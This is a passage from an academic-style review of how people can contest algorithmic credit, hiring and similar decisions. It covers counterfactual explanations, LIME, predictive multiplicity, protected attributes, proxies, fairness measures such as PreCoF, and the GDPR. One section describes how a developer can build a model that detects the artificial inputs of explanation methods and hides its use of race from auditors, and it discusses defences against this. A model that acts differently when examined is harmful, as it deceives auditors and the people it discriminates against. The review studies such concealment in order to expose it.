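| Somewhere inaccurate | The estimated probability for some similar input is wrong | The estimate for someone much like her is off, perhaps by too little to affect any decision |

If the features on record are correct, an epistemically wrong decision about Ana implies both of the weaker levels, since she counts as similar to herself. The reverse does not hold. Most models make mistakes somewhere, so showing a mistake in a case similar to Ana's is a weak argument for giving her the loan.

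### What a strange explanation proves

Selbst and Barocas argued in 2018 that explanations support a challenge when people combine them with their own intuitions about what makes sense. Freiesleben and colleagues give an example from German credit records. A decision tree refused an applicant who had asked for a loan of 1,344, but would have approved the same person for 1,382. It seems absurd that asking for slightly more money should turn a refusal into an approval. The tree was a poor model, correct in 68 per cent of test cases when approving everyone would have been correct in 70 per cent. But the oddity does not show whether the tree was wrong to refuse the smaller loan or would have been wrong to approve the larger one.

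Their first three theorems generalise this point. In each, they assume the person's intuition is correct and ask what follows when an explanation conflicts with it.

Theorem 1 concerns counterfactuals and the intuition that very similar people should receive the same decision. A nearby counterfactual shows that the model treats two such people differently. If the same decision is correct for both, the model is wrong about one of them, but not necessarily about the person who was refused.

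A small example makes this concrete. Suppose a lender uses one feature, on a scale from 0 to 1, and an applicant's true chance of repaying equals its value. The lender approves anyone whose estimated chance is above 0.5, but the model gets the estimate wrong:

$$\hat p(x)=\begin{cases}2x & \text{if } x<0.5\\ 2-2x & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

An applicant with a value of 0.2 gets an estimate of 0.4, and the lender refuses the loan. With a value of 0.26, the estimate would have been 0.52 and the loan approved. The applicant can rightly complain that such a small difference should not matter. But the true chances are 20 and 26 per cent, so the lender ought to refuse in both cases. The wrong decision is the hypothetical approval, so the complaint gives no reason to overturn the applicant's refusal. This example slightly adjusts a counterexample that Freiesleben and colleagues use.

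Theorem 2 concerns LIME and the intuition that a feature should push the decision in a particular direction, as when a higher income should never lower the estimated chance of repayment. If LIME gives income a negative coefficient, either the model is wrong or LIME's line is a bad copy of it. To exclude a bad copy, the theorem requires

$$E\left[(g(z)-\hat p(z))^2\right]<\mathrm{Var}(w_k z_k)$$

where $z$ is a randomly altered version of the case, $g$ is the line and $w_k$ its coefficient for the feature in question. The line's average squared error has to be smaller than the variation it attributes to that feature. The alterations must also stay within the neighbourhood and vary each feature independently. Under these conditions, the model's estimates are wrong somewhere nearby.

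Even that may not change any decision. In the one-feature example, LIME's slope for an applicant with a value of 0.6 is −2, which matches the model's slope exactly but has the opposite sign to the true one. The model estimates this applicant's chance at 0.8, when the true chance is 0.6. But the lender correctly approves everyone whose value is within 0.1 of this applicant's, because their true chances are all above 0.5.

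Theorem 3 pairs anchors with intuitions about sufficient reasons. Ana's anchor was that the bank refuses almost everyone in her district with an income of at most 30. Suppose anyone who earns at least 25 and owes nothing is in fact a safe borrower. Both the anchor and this rule cover debt-free people in the district who earn between 25 and 30. If these people make up a larger share of nearby cases than the anchor's error rate, the bank must be wrongly refusing some of them. If Ana does owe €5,000, the rule does not cover her, so the mistake she has found affects other people.

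This result needs a qualification because the rule covers Ben, who earns 25, owes nothing and lives in the district. If the rule is correct, the bank should have approved him, and his own refusal is epistemically wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues state the theorem for a person to whom the rule applies, but the rule doesn't apply to the person in their counterexample. Their broader claim about explanations still holds, because Ben can make his argument from the rule and the refusal letter, without the anchor.

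### When equally good models disagree

Freiesleben and colleagues then look for evidence that bears on the decision itself. One kind is predictive multiplicity, which occurs when models that are about equally accurate overall disagree about individuals. This can happen because training a model involves choices that the data do not determine, such as the type of model and the random numbers used to start training. For example, a formula without the district term might predict repayment as well as the bank's own but give Ana a score of 20, which would get her the loan.

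Suppose the bank trains 100 equally good models, of which 35 approve Ana and 65 refuse her. Only one decision is epistemically correct. If it is to approve her, 65 of the models are wrong about her, and if it is to refuse her, 35 are wrong. Theorem 4 puts this in general form:

$$P\left(\hat d(x)\neq d(x)\right)\ge\min\left\{P(\hat d(x)=1),\,P(\hat d(x)=0)\right\}$$

The estimated lower bound on the chance of error is therefore 0.35. This assumes that the features on record are correct and that the bank has no good reason to think its chosen model is better than the rest. The 100 models must also be independent random draws from the same selection process, chosen without regard to Ana's data. Otherwise, the bank could pick models that happen to agree with its decision. With a limited number of models, the estimate tends to be slightly too low.

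The theorem's probability applies to a model drawn at random, before anyone knows what it decides, and is not the chance that Ana's refusal is wrong. If the correct decision is to refuse her, all 65 refusing models are right, including the bank's. The bank could also reply that most of the models refuse her. The disagreement among the models shows that her result depended heavily on arbitrary choices. That is a strong reason to review the decision, but a weaker reason to reverse it than Freiesleben and colleagues suggest.

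Agreement among the models would not prove the refusal correct either. If all 100 predicted refusal, the bound would be zero, but the models could all have learned from the same unrepresentative data.

### Correcting the record and adding to it

Wrong data give Ana a more direct argument. If she proves that her debt is 0, her score is 30 − 0 − 10 = 20, and she qualifies under the bank's own rule. Theorem 5 states that a decision is epistemically contestable if the person proves their true features and the model gives a different decision for those features, provided that the model's decisions are epistemically correct. That last condition is hard to meet, but the bank would struggle to dispute it, because to keep refusing Ana after correcting her record, it would have to argue that the model it uses on everyone is unreliable.

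Correcting an error helps a person challenge a decision only if it changes the result. If Ana's true debt were 3, she would still have only 14 points after the correction and would not get the loan. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore recommend giving people the data used about them and what-if access, which lets them submit a limited number of alternative inputs and see the model's estimate for each. Ana could then check whether an error changes the result before gathering documents to prove it.

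A person can also accept that the record and the model are correct, but argue that the model left something out. Freiesleben and colleagues call this overruling evidence. A student accused of cheating might show the professor handwritten notes and earlier drafts, and the professor would take them into account. Ana might show that she has paid her rent on time for ten years, which the bank's formula ignores. The argument relies on the principle of total evidence, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap discussed in 1947: beliefs should be based on all the available evidence. On this view, the bank cannot defend refusing Ana by saying that its form has no box for rent.

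Theorem 6 supports this. Under the theorem, if one ideal model uses more features than another, it makes no more normatively incorrect decisions on average. If this is measured by counting mistakes, it is guaranteed only when the approval threshold is 50 per cent. Suppose a bank with a threshold of 80 per cent approves 200 people who each have an 85 per cent chance of repaying, and 30 default. New evidence then shows that 100 of them have a 75 per cent chance and 100 have a 95 per cent chance. The bank now refuses the first group, of whom 75 would have repaid, and approves the second, of whom 5 default, so its mistakes rise from 30 to 80.

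The bank is still better off by its own standards. A threshold of 80 per cent makes sense if a default is four times as bad as a lost customer, and with that weighting the total for its mistakes falls from 120 to 95. So the principle holds when mistakes are weighted this way. But it is only that decisions improve on average, and in this example most of the people whose result changed were good borrowers who lost a loan.

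In practice, the bank has no model for weighing ten years of rent payments, so Ana has to explain why they matter and a person at the bank has to judge her explanation. Ana also chooses what to submit and is unlikely to volunteer evidence against herself, so the bank learns more about her but not everything. Freiesleben and colleagues consider evidence submitted by the applicant most important when the bank's model predicts poorly or is uncertain about that person.

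### How far the two accounts agree

Huang and Grote hold that the right counterfactual can support a challenge, while Freiesleben and colleagues hold that explanations, even with correct intuitions, give too little reason to overturn a decision. Most of this disagreement comes from using different standards of evidence. The table applies both standards to the kinds of evidence they discuss.

| Evidence | Enough for a review? | Enough for a reversal? |
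|---|---|---|
| An explanation that conflicts with a correct intuition | Sometimes | No, if it shows only an error about similar people |
| A counterfactual on an inadmissible feature | Yes, if the dependence is robust | Depends on the rules that apply |
| Equally good models that disagree about the person | Yes | Doubtful without further evidence |
| A proven error in the record that changes the result | Yes | Yes, if the decision-maker stands by its model |
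| Relevant facts that the model did not use | Yes | Yes, if they move the odds across the threshold |

Yaojun's diagnosis belongs in the last row if the hospital's model did not use it. Neither account implies that a counterfactual would be enough to win his case.

A difference remains over discrimination, because Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set ethical objections aside. If ethnicity helped to predict repayment, a refusal that depended on it could be epistemically correct by their definition, and their theorems would give the applicant no grounds for complaint. For a challenge like Kenji's, the counterfactual is direct evidence of what the employer did wrong. The theorems limit only what explanations can prove about a model's accuracy, so an explanation may still help prove that a decision broke a rule.

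The accounts also make different assumptions about the decision-maker. Freiesleben and colleagues imagine a bank that wants to lend to everyone who would repay, and so welcomes evidence that it has misjudged someone. They leave open who should provide that evidence when the bank's interests diverge from the applicant's, and Huang and Grote start from that question.

### Letting the person ask the questions

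As a remedy, Huang and Grote propose letting decision subjects test a limited number of their own counterfactuals. Behm could have asked whether a better test result would have got him an interview, and then whether being of a different ethnicity would have. An employer could no longer tell him only that a doctorate would have helped, which is true but useless. He could also use facts the employer didn't know, such as his medical history.

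With two queries, Ana could ask about a debt of 0 and a district value of 0. Both would return approvals. The first would help if her record is wrong, and the second if the bank may not take her address into account. A third query about a higher income would give her nothing to use in a complaint. Huang and Grote describe two ways to choose a small number of queries. A person can test the most plausible suspicions first, or spread the queries over different areas, such as demographic and financial features.

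Many people would not know what to suspect. A patient with a headache knows their own habits better than the doctor, but may not realise which of them matter. Behm knew about his disorder but might not have connected it with a personality test. Huang and Grote suggest publishing summaries of which features a model relies on most and, more ambitiously, providing case workers who have legal, statistical and specialist knowledge. A case worker who had handled similar complaints could tell Behm to ask about the test, or tell Yaojun to ask how his diet and medical conditions affect the prediction.

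The queries can reveal the model, as a list of several suggestions can, and leak information about people in its training data. This happens faster if the answers include the model's estimate as well as the decision, as they do in the what-if access that Freiesleben and colleagues describe. If Ana could see scores and knew that her bank's formula was linear, she would need only three queries. Her score of 10 would become 11 if her income were 1 higher, 12 if her debt were 1 lower, and 20 if her district were 0, and these differences would give her every weight in the formula. Answers of "approve" or "refuse" reveal less, so the bank could allow more queries. But any limit on queries makes it more likely that a wronged applicant will run out of them before finding the evidence.

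Queries could also help people game the model. Huang and Grote note that people who are already privileged can do this more easily, so it could worsen inequality over time. Case workers cost money, and giving them access to the model may conflict with trade secrets. Institutions might also object that nobody demands such openness from human decision-makers.

Huang and Grote do not settle how much cost is tolerable, but they reply that the alternatives also have drawbacks. If independent experts vet models for safety and nobody explains individual decisions, people lose the ability to act on their own behalf. Their proposal is philosophical, and they report no trial of it. Showing people their records is the cheapest part of the proposal and has the clearest benefit. Queries and case workers are easier to justify where a refusal does serious harm or where the model is often wrong.

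### Challenging more than one decision

Some researchers use "contestability" to mean more than the ability to challenge a single result. Alfrink and colleagues define contestable AI as open to human intervention throughout a system's life, including during its design. From a literature review, they derived five features such a system should have and six practices for developing it. *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023) describes the framework as not yet validated, with too little guidance and too few examples for practitioners.

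On this broader view, Ana could object to the bank using anyone's address, or to automated lending itself. Huang and Grote treat those questions as part of justifying the model, because they call for different information. Counterfactuals about Ana cannot show whether the model treats the whole district unfairly, and statistics on the district would not show whether the bank recorded her debt correctly. The narrower definition makes it easier to say what information she should receive, but a bank could meet it in full and still give her no way to question the rule itself.

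To object to a rule, a person needs a standard to judge it by. In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) distinguish explanations, which help people understand how a decision was made, from justifications, which show that it was appropriate by some norm. "Your address lowered your score by ten points" explains part of why the bank refused Ana. To justify that part, the bank would have to show that it is allowed to use addresses and that doing so serves a legitimate purpose. In *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) argue that automated decisions are acceptable only if the people who receive them consider them justified.

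Henin and Le Métayer built a formal system around this idea in 2021. Their tool, Algocate, lets people challenge a decision by appealing to norms, and generates evidence for and against it. Freiesleben and colleagues approve of the idea but consider the tool hard to use in practice, because someone has to write out all the relevant norms in logical form and rank the strength of every argument. Their approach avoids this by holding the decision-maker to a single norm, its threshold. This makes the mathematics manageable but leaves out most moral objections.

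### What people do with a right to appeal

People regard explanations as the basis of an appeal. In *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), a qualitative study with participants from four countries, one American said, "You need the explanation to make the appeal." Participants mentioned that an explanation could reveal incorrect data behind a poor credit score. They also saw that an explanation might persuade someone not to appeal, or show that the person needed advice on how to improve.

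In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) tested how explanations and appeals affect people's sense of fairness. They told 267 online participants about Kim, whose loan application a bank had rejected. Each participant read one version of the story, with or without an explanation, with or without a human overseeing the decision, and with no appeal or one of two kinds of appeal. Participants then rated the fairness of the process and of the information Kim received.

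Explanations raised ratings of how fair the information seemed, and accounted for 22 per cent of the variation in those ratings that the other factors left unexplained. The right to appeal raised ratings of how fair the process seemed, and the corresponding figure was 14 per cent. Human oversight of the original decision had no detectable effect on those process ratings. In an earlier experiment by Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues, no appeal design made people feel more fairly treated, so the benefit of appeals may depend on the setting or on how researchers measure fairness.

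Participants still doubted that Kim had much of a say. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated Kim's voice in the process at −1.84 without an appeal, and at −0.81 or −0.65 with one, depending on the kind of appeal. Ratings of Kim's influence over the outcome rose only from −1.69 to −1.21 or −1.30. These breakdowns were exploratory, but they suggest that people can find a process fairer without believing that an appeal would achieve much.

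The appeal improved fairness ratings about equally whether or not Kim had received an explanation. The data were roughly 13 times more likely if the explanation did not change the appeal's effect than if it did. But someone who doesn't know why the bank refused them has little to put in an appeal. Fairness ratings therefore don't measure whether an explanation helps people contest a decision, and nobody in this experiment had to write an appeal or try to win one.

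Interviews give a better idea of what a challenge involves. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues asked 21 people who had rented out their homes for short stays to imagine that a system designed for the city of Amsterdam had flagged their home as a likely illegal holiday rental. After someone reports an address, the system estimates the probability that the owner is breaking the rules. The city had not put the system into use, so participants could only describe what they would do.

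Participants wanted information that would help them understand the result and act on it, and they also wanted to discuss the result with officials and outside advisers. They asked for support from the city and from other people in the same position, and for clarity about who was responsible for what. This is consistent with the argument for case workers, but it also suggests that a case worker employed by the decision-maker might not be enough, since participants wanted outside help too.

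For people with little power, understanding a refusal may be a smaller problem than contesting it. Harvard CRCS's *Contestability on the Margins* reports on research into applications for public services in India and the United States, from the first form to the appeal. People needed to know why they were turned down to challenge the decision, but that was not enough, because some were afraid to contest it and others had no access to legal knowledge.

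Other people never appeal at all. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) cites a survey by Myers West in which 245 users had chosen not to appeal. Some did not know how to, and some did not expect a reply. A better explanation of the decision would have done little to help either group.

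## What changes when protected attributes are included or left out?

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as ethnicity, sex or age, whose use in decisions the law restricts. Suppose Ana belongs to an ethnic minority and suspects that the bank refused her because of it. The bank's letter mentions her debt but not her ethnicity. The model may not use ethnicity. Or it may use ethnicity, but the bank has set its explanation method never to vary that attribute. Or the method's output may have shown that ethnicity made the difference, and the bank left that out of the letter.

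The bank therefore chooses separately what the model uses, what the explanation method may vary, and what the applicant gets to read. Ana sees only the result of these choices. If the bank subtracted ten points for her ethnicity instead of her address, her score would still be 10, and it would still be true that she would have got the loan if she had no debt. A true counterfactual can hide an unfair bias, as *Adequate and fair explanations* (2020) points out.

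### Why one search rarely serves both purposes

Huang and Grote observe that a search for recourse leaves out features people cannot change, such as ethnicity or, in an example from Greene and colleagues, native language. But people often need information about those features to challenge a decision as discriminatory. A bank that reuses its recourse software to check for discrimination could therefore miss it because the software excludes those features.

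Many methods reject counterfactuals that describe an unlikely person, which can also hide bias. Goethals, Martens and Calders (2023), in *PreCoF*, imagine hiring data in which all the men are tall and all the women are short. A method limited to realistic cases would never show that a woman would have got the job if she were taller, because the data contain no tall women. Someone looking for sex discrimination needs to know this.

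### Why single tests miss joint effects

Changing one protected attribute at a time may not be enough to change a decision. Suppose a lender subtracts six points from women's scores and six from those of minority applicants, and a minority woman falls ten points short. Changing only her sex leaves her four points short, and so does changing only her ethnicity. Changing both gets her the loan. Both changes are also needed if the lender instead gives a bonus only to white men.

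A full check therefore has to cover every combination of changes, which means 31 tests per person for five yes-or-no attributes. Most will find nothing, but nobody can know in advance which to skip.

A penalty that applies only to minority women is easier to find this way, since changing either attribute removes it. Approval rates by sex or ethnicity alone can still hide it. Suppose a lender approves 80 per cent of minority men and white women but only 20 per cent of minority women and white men. If the four groups are equally large, each sex and each ethnicity has an approval rate of 50 per cent. Goethals and colleagues call this problem "fairness gerrymandering". Detecting it requires checking fairness for groups of people who share several protected attributes, which *Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness* (2026) calls subgroup fairness. Five yes-or-no attributes produce 32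 such groups, so 1,000 refused applicants would average only about 31 per group.

### When the model has no ethnicity input

The bank's formula uses only income, debt and district, so changing the ethnicity recorded in Ana's file leaves her score at 10. Changing her district from 1 to 0 raises it to 20, which gets her the loan. If most people in the district belong to her minority, then district is a proxy, a permitted feature that carries information about a protected attribute. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) also gives location as an example and concludes that leaving demographic data out of a model does not prevent indirect discrimination.

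If the bank removed every feature that correlates with ethnicity, it might have almost none left. Goethals and colleagues note that field of study correlates with gender but is too important to ignore in hiring. They also cite the example of height, which may be a valid criterion for hiring firefighters but would only be a proxy for gender when choosing a chief executive. So Ana can use the counterfactual about her district to ask the bank for a justification, but the counterfactual does not show that the bank lacks one.

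### What if Ana had belonged to another group?

Changing one input to a model is different from asking how Ana's life would have gone if she had belonged to the majority. She might have lived elsewhere. Kusner and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), base a definition of fairness on this second question. They use a causal model of the kind that Karimi and colleagues use for recourse, and require a person's prediction to stay the same if the protected attribute, and everything that depends on it, had been different:

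$$P\left(\hat Y_{A\leftarrow a}(U)=y\mid X=x,A=a\right)=P\left(\hat Y_{A\leftarrow a'}(U)=y\mid X=x,A=a\right)$$

Here $A$ is the protected attribute, $X$ the other features, and $U$ the background factors that do not depend on $A$. $\hat Y_{A\leftarrow a'}$ is the prediction after we set $A$ to $a'$ and recompute everything that depends on it. The equation must hold for every prediction $y$ and every alternative value $a'$.

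Suppose landlords outside the district turn away minority tenants, and that this is the only reason anyone rents there:

district = ethnicity × renter

Ethnicity is 1 for members of the minority, and renter is 1 for people who rent. Ana rents, so her district is 1. If we change her ethnicity from 1 to 0 but she still rents, her district becomes 0 and her score rises to 20. So the formula fails the test even though ethnicity is not one of its inputs.

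The result depends on the equation. If Ana lived in the district because she had inherited a flat there, changing her ethnicity might not change her address, and the refusal would stand. But if her parents bought that flat because nobody would sell to them elsewhere, changing her ethnicity should change her address. Her income may also depend on her ethnicity if employers discriminate. One way to satisfy the definition is to use only features that do not depend on the protected attribute. For Ana's bank, that could rule out both district and income.

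Goethals and colleagues object that such causal models rest on untestable assumptions and that the method does not scale to large problems. They add that discrimination law in several countries does not require a causal link to the protected attribute, so the definition may miss cases that the law covers. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) mentions extensions that count only some causal paths. For instance, one could object to the effect of ethnicity on lending through residence but accept its effect through income. These extensions still require an accurate causal graph, which the paper describes as hard to build, and someone has to decide which paths are acceptable.

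### Can ethnicity vary on its own?

A causal model represents sex or ethnicity as a trait that a person has independently of society, and things like housing and pay as its effects. In 2020, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann made the deeper objection that many of these supposed effects are part of what it means to belong to the group. Being a member of Ana's minority may partly consist in facing certain landlords, employers and expectations. If so, we cannot change her ethnicity while leaving the rest of society as it is, or remove those experiences one by one and assume that the category keeps its meaning.

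One reply is that we can test a decision-maker by changing what it sees, without changing anyone's ethnicity. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers otherwise identical CVs under different names. Applicants with white-sounding names were more likely to get an interview than those with African-American-sounding names. Similarly, if a model has an ethnicity input, anyone with access can change it and see whether the decision changes. This works when a model uses the attribute directly, but it does not help Ana, whose bank records her address instead of her ethnicity.

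Another reply is to compare real people. Goethals and colleagues describe FlipTest, which pairs each woman with a man to minimize the total difference within pairs, then examines the pairs who received different decisions. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* matches people on merit, which also needs no causal graph.

Matching avoids imagining a different Ana, but someone must still decide which differences count. If the bank matches her with a majority applicant who has the same income, debt and district, it refuses both, and the comparison shows no difference in treatment. If it matches only on income and debt, her counterpart outside the district scores 20 and gets the loan. The second comparison is right only if a person's address should not count as merit. Matching cannot settle that question, which is what Ana and the bank disagree about.

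### Finding patterns across many counterfactuals

PreCoF, the method of Goethals and colleagues, looks for two kinds of bias. Explicit bias means that changing only the protected attribute reverses a person's unfavourable decision. To find it, the method counts the people in each group for whom this is true. Implicit bias means that a model without the attribute puts a group at a disadvantage through other features. For this, the method changes each refused person's other features one at a time. It tries ten values spread across the range of a numerical feature and up to ten common values of a categorical one. It then calculates

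$$\mathrm{PreCoF}(j)=\mathrm{CoF}(j,s)-\mathrm{CoF}(j,ns)$$

where $\mathrm{CoF}(j,s)$ is the share of refused people in the protected group whose decision changes when only feature $j$ changes, and $\mathrm{CoF}(j,ns)$ is the same share for everyone else. The feature with the highest value is the one to investigate first.

In a small example, a model predicts that pupils will fail if they attend a certain school or have a low IQ. It predicts failure for four of five girls and three of five boys. Changing school would reverse the prediction for all four of those girls but only one of the three boys, so the value for school is the difference between those shares, 1 − 1/3, or two-thirds. Hobby reveals a pupil's gender perfectly in these data, but its value is zero because the model doesn't use it. An older measure, which looks for a feature that statistically accounts for the gap between girls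 and boys, would attribute the whole gap to hobby.

Goethals and colleagues then trained models on real data. The table shows the percentage-point gap between the two groups in the share of people who received a favourable prediction. Each row also names the feature with the highest PreCoF value.

| Data and groups | Feature | Gap when the model uses the protected attribute | Gap without that attribute | Gap without the attribute or the named feature |
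|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law students, white and non-white | Entrance-exam score | 15.9 | 14.3 | 7.5 |
| Adults' incomes, men and women | Marital status | 17.0 | 17.1 | 16.8 |
| School pupils, boys and girls | School attended | 4.3 | 11.5 | 6.6 |

In the law data, the model that used race gave 45 people in the test set an unfavourable prediction that would have been favourable if they were white. Only 3 people were in the opposite position. Removing race made such counterfactuals impossible but reduced the gap by just 1.6 points, so an applicant would have lost the simplest evidence of discrimination while most of the disadvantage remained.

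Removing a protected attribute can widen the gap between groups, as it did with the pupils' data. Girls had higher average marks than boys, but more of them attended the school with lower marks. The model that used gender raised girls' predictions somewhat to reflect their better results, and three boys would have received a favourable prediction if they had been girls. Without gender, the school still lowered girls' predictions and nothing offset this, so the gap grew from 4.3 to 11.5 points.

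PreCoF changes only one feature at a time, so it can miss a disadvantaged group whose members need several changes. Goethals and colleagues saw this in records from COMPAS, a system that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Every feature appeared more often in the counterfactuals of defendants who were not African-American, because African-American defendants with unfavourable predictions were further from the model's decision boundary. PreCoF would therefore flag no feature as disadvantaging African-American defendants, even though they would have to change more to get a favourable prediction.

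### When leaving the attribute out does help

Researchers have long criticised "fairness through unawareness", the practice of leaving protected attributes out of a model, because proxies for those attributes remain and the model may become less accurate. *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* (Höltgen and Oliver, 2025) tested how much these objections matter in practice by training models with and without sex, race or citizenship on two sets of US census data and one set of records on unemployed people in Switzerland. Leaving the attribute out never reduced accuracy by as much as 1 per cent and sometimes increased it. The gap between groups in favourable predictions usually shrank by much more, in some cases by 80 per cent.

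Part of the reason is how logistic regression works. This common type of model adds up a weighted score and converts it into a probability, using a curve that is steepest at 50 per cent. Belonging to a group adds or subtracts the same number of points for everyone. If that difference in points gives two otherwise identical people from different groups probabilities of 90 and 95 per cent, it would give another such pair 50 and 68 per cent. An adjustment that barely matters for people with very high scores can therefore decide the outcome for people near the threshold. If approval requires 50 per cent, everyone in the favoured group between 50 and 68 per cent is approved, while their counterparts in the other group are not.

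Höltgen and Oliver argue that developers should have to justify using a protected attribute, since a model without it may be just as accurate. They do not regard leaving the attribute out ("unawareness") as sufficient for fairness. They measure fairness by the gap in favourable predictions between groups, and assume that narrowing this gap is often desirable if accuracy hardly suffers.

*Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) shows that unawareness can also leave everyone worse off when another feature predicts the outcome differently in each group. Suppose two-thirds of women in part-time work would repay a loan but only one-third of those in full-time work would, while the reverse is true of men. If the four groups are equally large, a lender that requires a 60 per cent chance of repayment and whose model includes sex approves half of the women and half of the men. Without that information,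 every applicant appears to have a 50 per cent chance, so the lender approves nobody. Such an extreme case is unlikely in real data, but a milder version of the problem does occur in the pupils' results.

### Hiding discrimination from an explanation method

Even when a model uses race, LIME and SHAP may fail to reveal it, as Slack and colleagues demonstrated in 2020. Both methods learn about a model by submitting altered versions of real cases, many of which combine features in ways no real person does. A dishonest developer can build a model that detects these artificial cases. The model uses race to decide about real people but applies a harmless rule to the artificial cases, so the explanation describes the harmless rule.

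One defence is to generate more realistic alterations that the model cannot easily distinguish from real applications. Another is to check whether the model behaves differently on real and artificial inputs. Both can fail if the developer's detector is better than the auditor's. PreCoF probably has the same weakness, since it deliberately allows unrealistic changes. Comparing the decisions that real applicants received avoids this weakness, because the model has to discriminate in those decisions for the scheme to work. It can reveal a gap between groups, but not its cause.

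This kind of concealment takes deliberate effort, so it matters most when the company being examined supplies the model or the explanations. A bank with less technical skill could achieve much the same result by leaving ethnicity out of its letters.

### What people do when they see gender in an explanation

Some decision-makers hope that explanations will help their staff notice and correct discrimination. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested this with 600 people recruited online. Participants read 14 short biographies, each with an AI recommendation, and decided whether the person was a professor or a teacher. Six of the recommendations were wrong, and all six followed gender stereotypes, labeling three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

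Some participants saw no explanation. Others saw the highlighted words that one of two models relied on. The first model relied on relevant words, such as "research", and the second on words associated with gender, such as "husband" or "dance". Participants rated the first model fairer, at 3.53 on a five-point scale compared with 2.54 for the second, even though both models gave the same 14 recommendations.

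Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?* reports that people who saw the gendered words also rejected recommendations more often, by 4.5 percentage points. But they did not get better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. Accuracy was 59 per cent without explanations, 57 per cent with relevant words and 58 per cent with gendered words, with no statistically significant differences.

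The distribution of mistakes did change. Without explanations, participants mistook 41 per cent of female professors for teachers but only 22 per cent of male professors. Explanations with gendered words halved this gap, to about 10 points, because participants made fewer such mistakes about women and more about men. Explanations with relevant words widened the gap. Whether halving it is an improvement depends on whether the goal is equal error rates or fewer errors. In either case, the fairness ratings do not indicate whether the recommendations were correct.

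Goyal and colleagues studied what happens when an explanation shows only a proxy. They asked 350 people to predict whether loan applicants would repay on time. The AI model predicted timely repayment for 60 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women. Some versions of the model used gender directly, and others used the applicant's university, which could be a women's college. Explanations showed how much each feature contributed to the prediction.

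Participants were more likely to notice that the model was unfair when the explanation included gender, but not when it included university. In both versions, explanations led participants to approve fewer women, while their approval of men did not change significantly in the version that used gender. Goyal and colleagues suggest that an explanation may help people rationalise a biased prediction instead of questioning it. In contrast, Schoeffer and colleagues found that gendered words made people resist the stereotype. The tasks and measures differed, so we can't tell from either experiment what loan officers would do when they see gender in an explanation.

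Participants then learned that the model was biased, and some also learned which universities had mostly female students. In the version that used university, learning both facts and seeing explanations made people more aware of the unfairness and led them to approve more women. Without explanations, learning both facts raised awareness but did not make decisions significantly more equal. Participants always received the information halfway through, so practice may account for part of the change. The findings suggest that a loan officer at Ana's bank who sees "district: −10" also needs to know who lives in that district.

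### When recourse costs one group more

A model can refuse two groups at the same rate and still make it harder for refused applicants in one group to qualify. Suppose a bank refuses 20 per cent of each group, but refused majority applicants typically score 18 and refused minority applicants typically score 10. To reach the threshold of 20, the majority applicants would have to repay €1,000 of debt and the minority applicants €5,000. Measures that only compare refusal rates do not detect this difference.

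Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Equalizing Recourse across Groups*, compare the average distance from the approval boundary among the refused members of each group, and train models to make these averages more equal. But a bank could lower the minority's average without making recourse easier for anyone, by also refusing minority applicants who only just qualified and would therefore be close to the boundary.

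Two applicants who are equally far from approval may also need unequal effort to reach it. Suppose Ana, a minority applicant, and a majority applicant each need ten more points, and a training course would raise their pay. The course would raise the majority applicant's pay by €10,000 but Ana's by only €5,000, because employers pay minority workers less. Ana would therefore have to do more to get approved. In *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2022) account for this by comparing the effort people need once the consequences of their actions are included. For an individual, they ask whether recourse would have taken the same effort if the person had belonged to another group.

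Von Kügelgen and colleagues' approach needs a causal model, so it raises the same doubts about hypothetically changing someone's group. But it also helps locate a possible remedy. If unequal pay causes the difference between groups, the bank can change its formula to compensate, or employers can pay minority workers the same as others. The researchers discuss whether intervening in society may sometimes be better than constraining the model.

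### Why a test for discrimination needs protected data

A bank can leave ethnicity out of its model and still record it elsewhere. In their experiments, Goethals and colleagues trained a model without the protected attribute but kept it in a separate copy of the data so that they could compare the groups afterwards.

Without such records, the bank cannot tell harmless patterns from discriminatory ones. Suppose it refused 100 people, 45 of them from Ana's minority, and would have approved 40 of the 100 at a different address. If 36 of those 40 belong to the minority, a different address would have helped 80 per cent of the refused minority applicants (36 of 45) but 7 per cent of the others (4 of 55). The PreCoF value for district would be 73 percentage points. If 18 of the 40 belong to the minority, the share is 40 per cent in both groups and the value is zero. The model and every individual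 counterfactual are the same in both cases.

Guessing people's ethnicity from their address would not solve this. The bank would count everyone in the district as a minority applicant, so the test would show a large gap even if its population were no different from the rest of the town's. Guessing from names might work better, but errors could still hide a real gap or create a false one.

Researchers face the same lack of data. Goyal and colleagues could not study gender bias in their real loan records because these did not include gender, which US lenders are not allowed to consider. They had to invent a gender and a university for each applicant.

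Keeping protected data has its own risks because the bank could misuse or leak it. The bank could reduce these risks by storing the data apart from its lending system and letting only an auditor combine the two. Even if the bank lets Ana query its model, she cannot run the test herself because she does not have the other applicants' records.

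## What kind of explanation does the law require?

In the European Union, Ana could rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Consumer Credit Directive and, for some decisions, the AI Act. In the United States, a lender would have to give her a short list of reasons. The EU rules mainly help people contest decisions, while the US Congress also wanted refused applicants to learn how to qualify.

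### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may make such decisions if a contract requires them, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises them. In the first two cases, Article 22(3) gives the person the right to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Under Article 15(1)(h), the person can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

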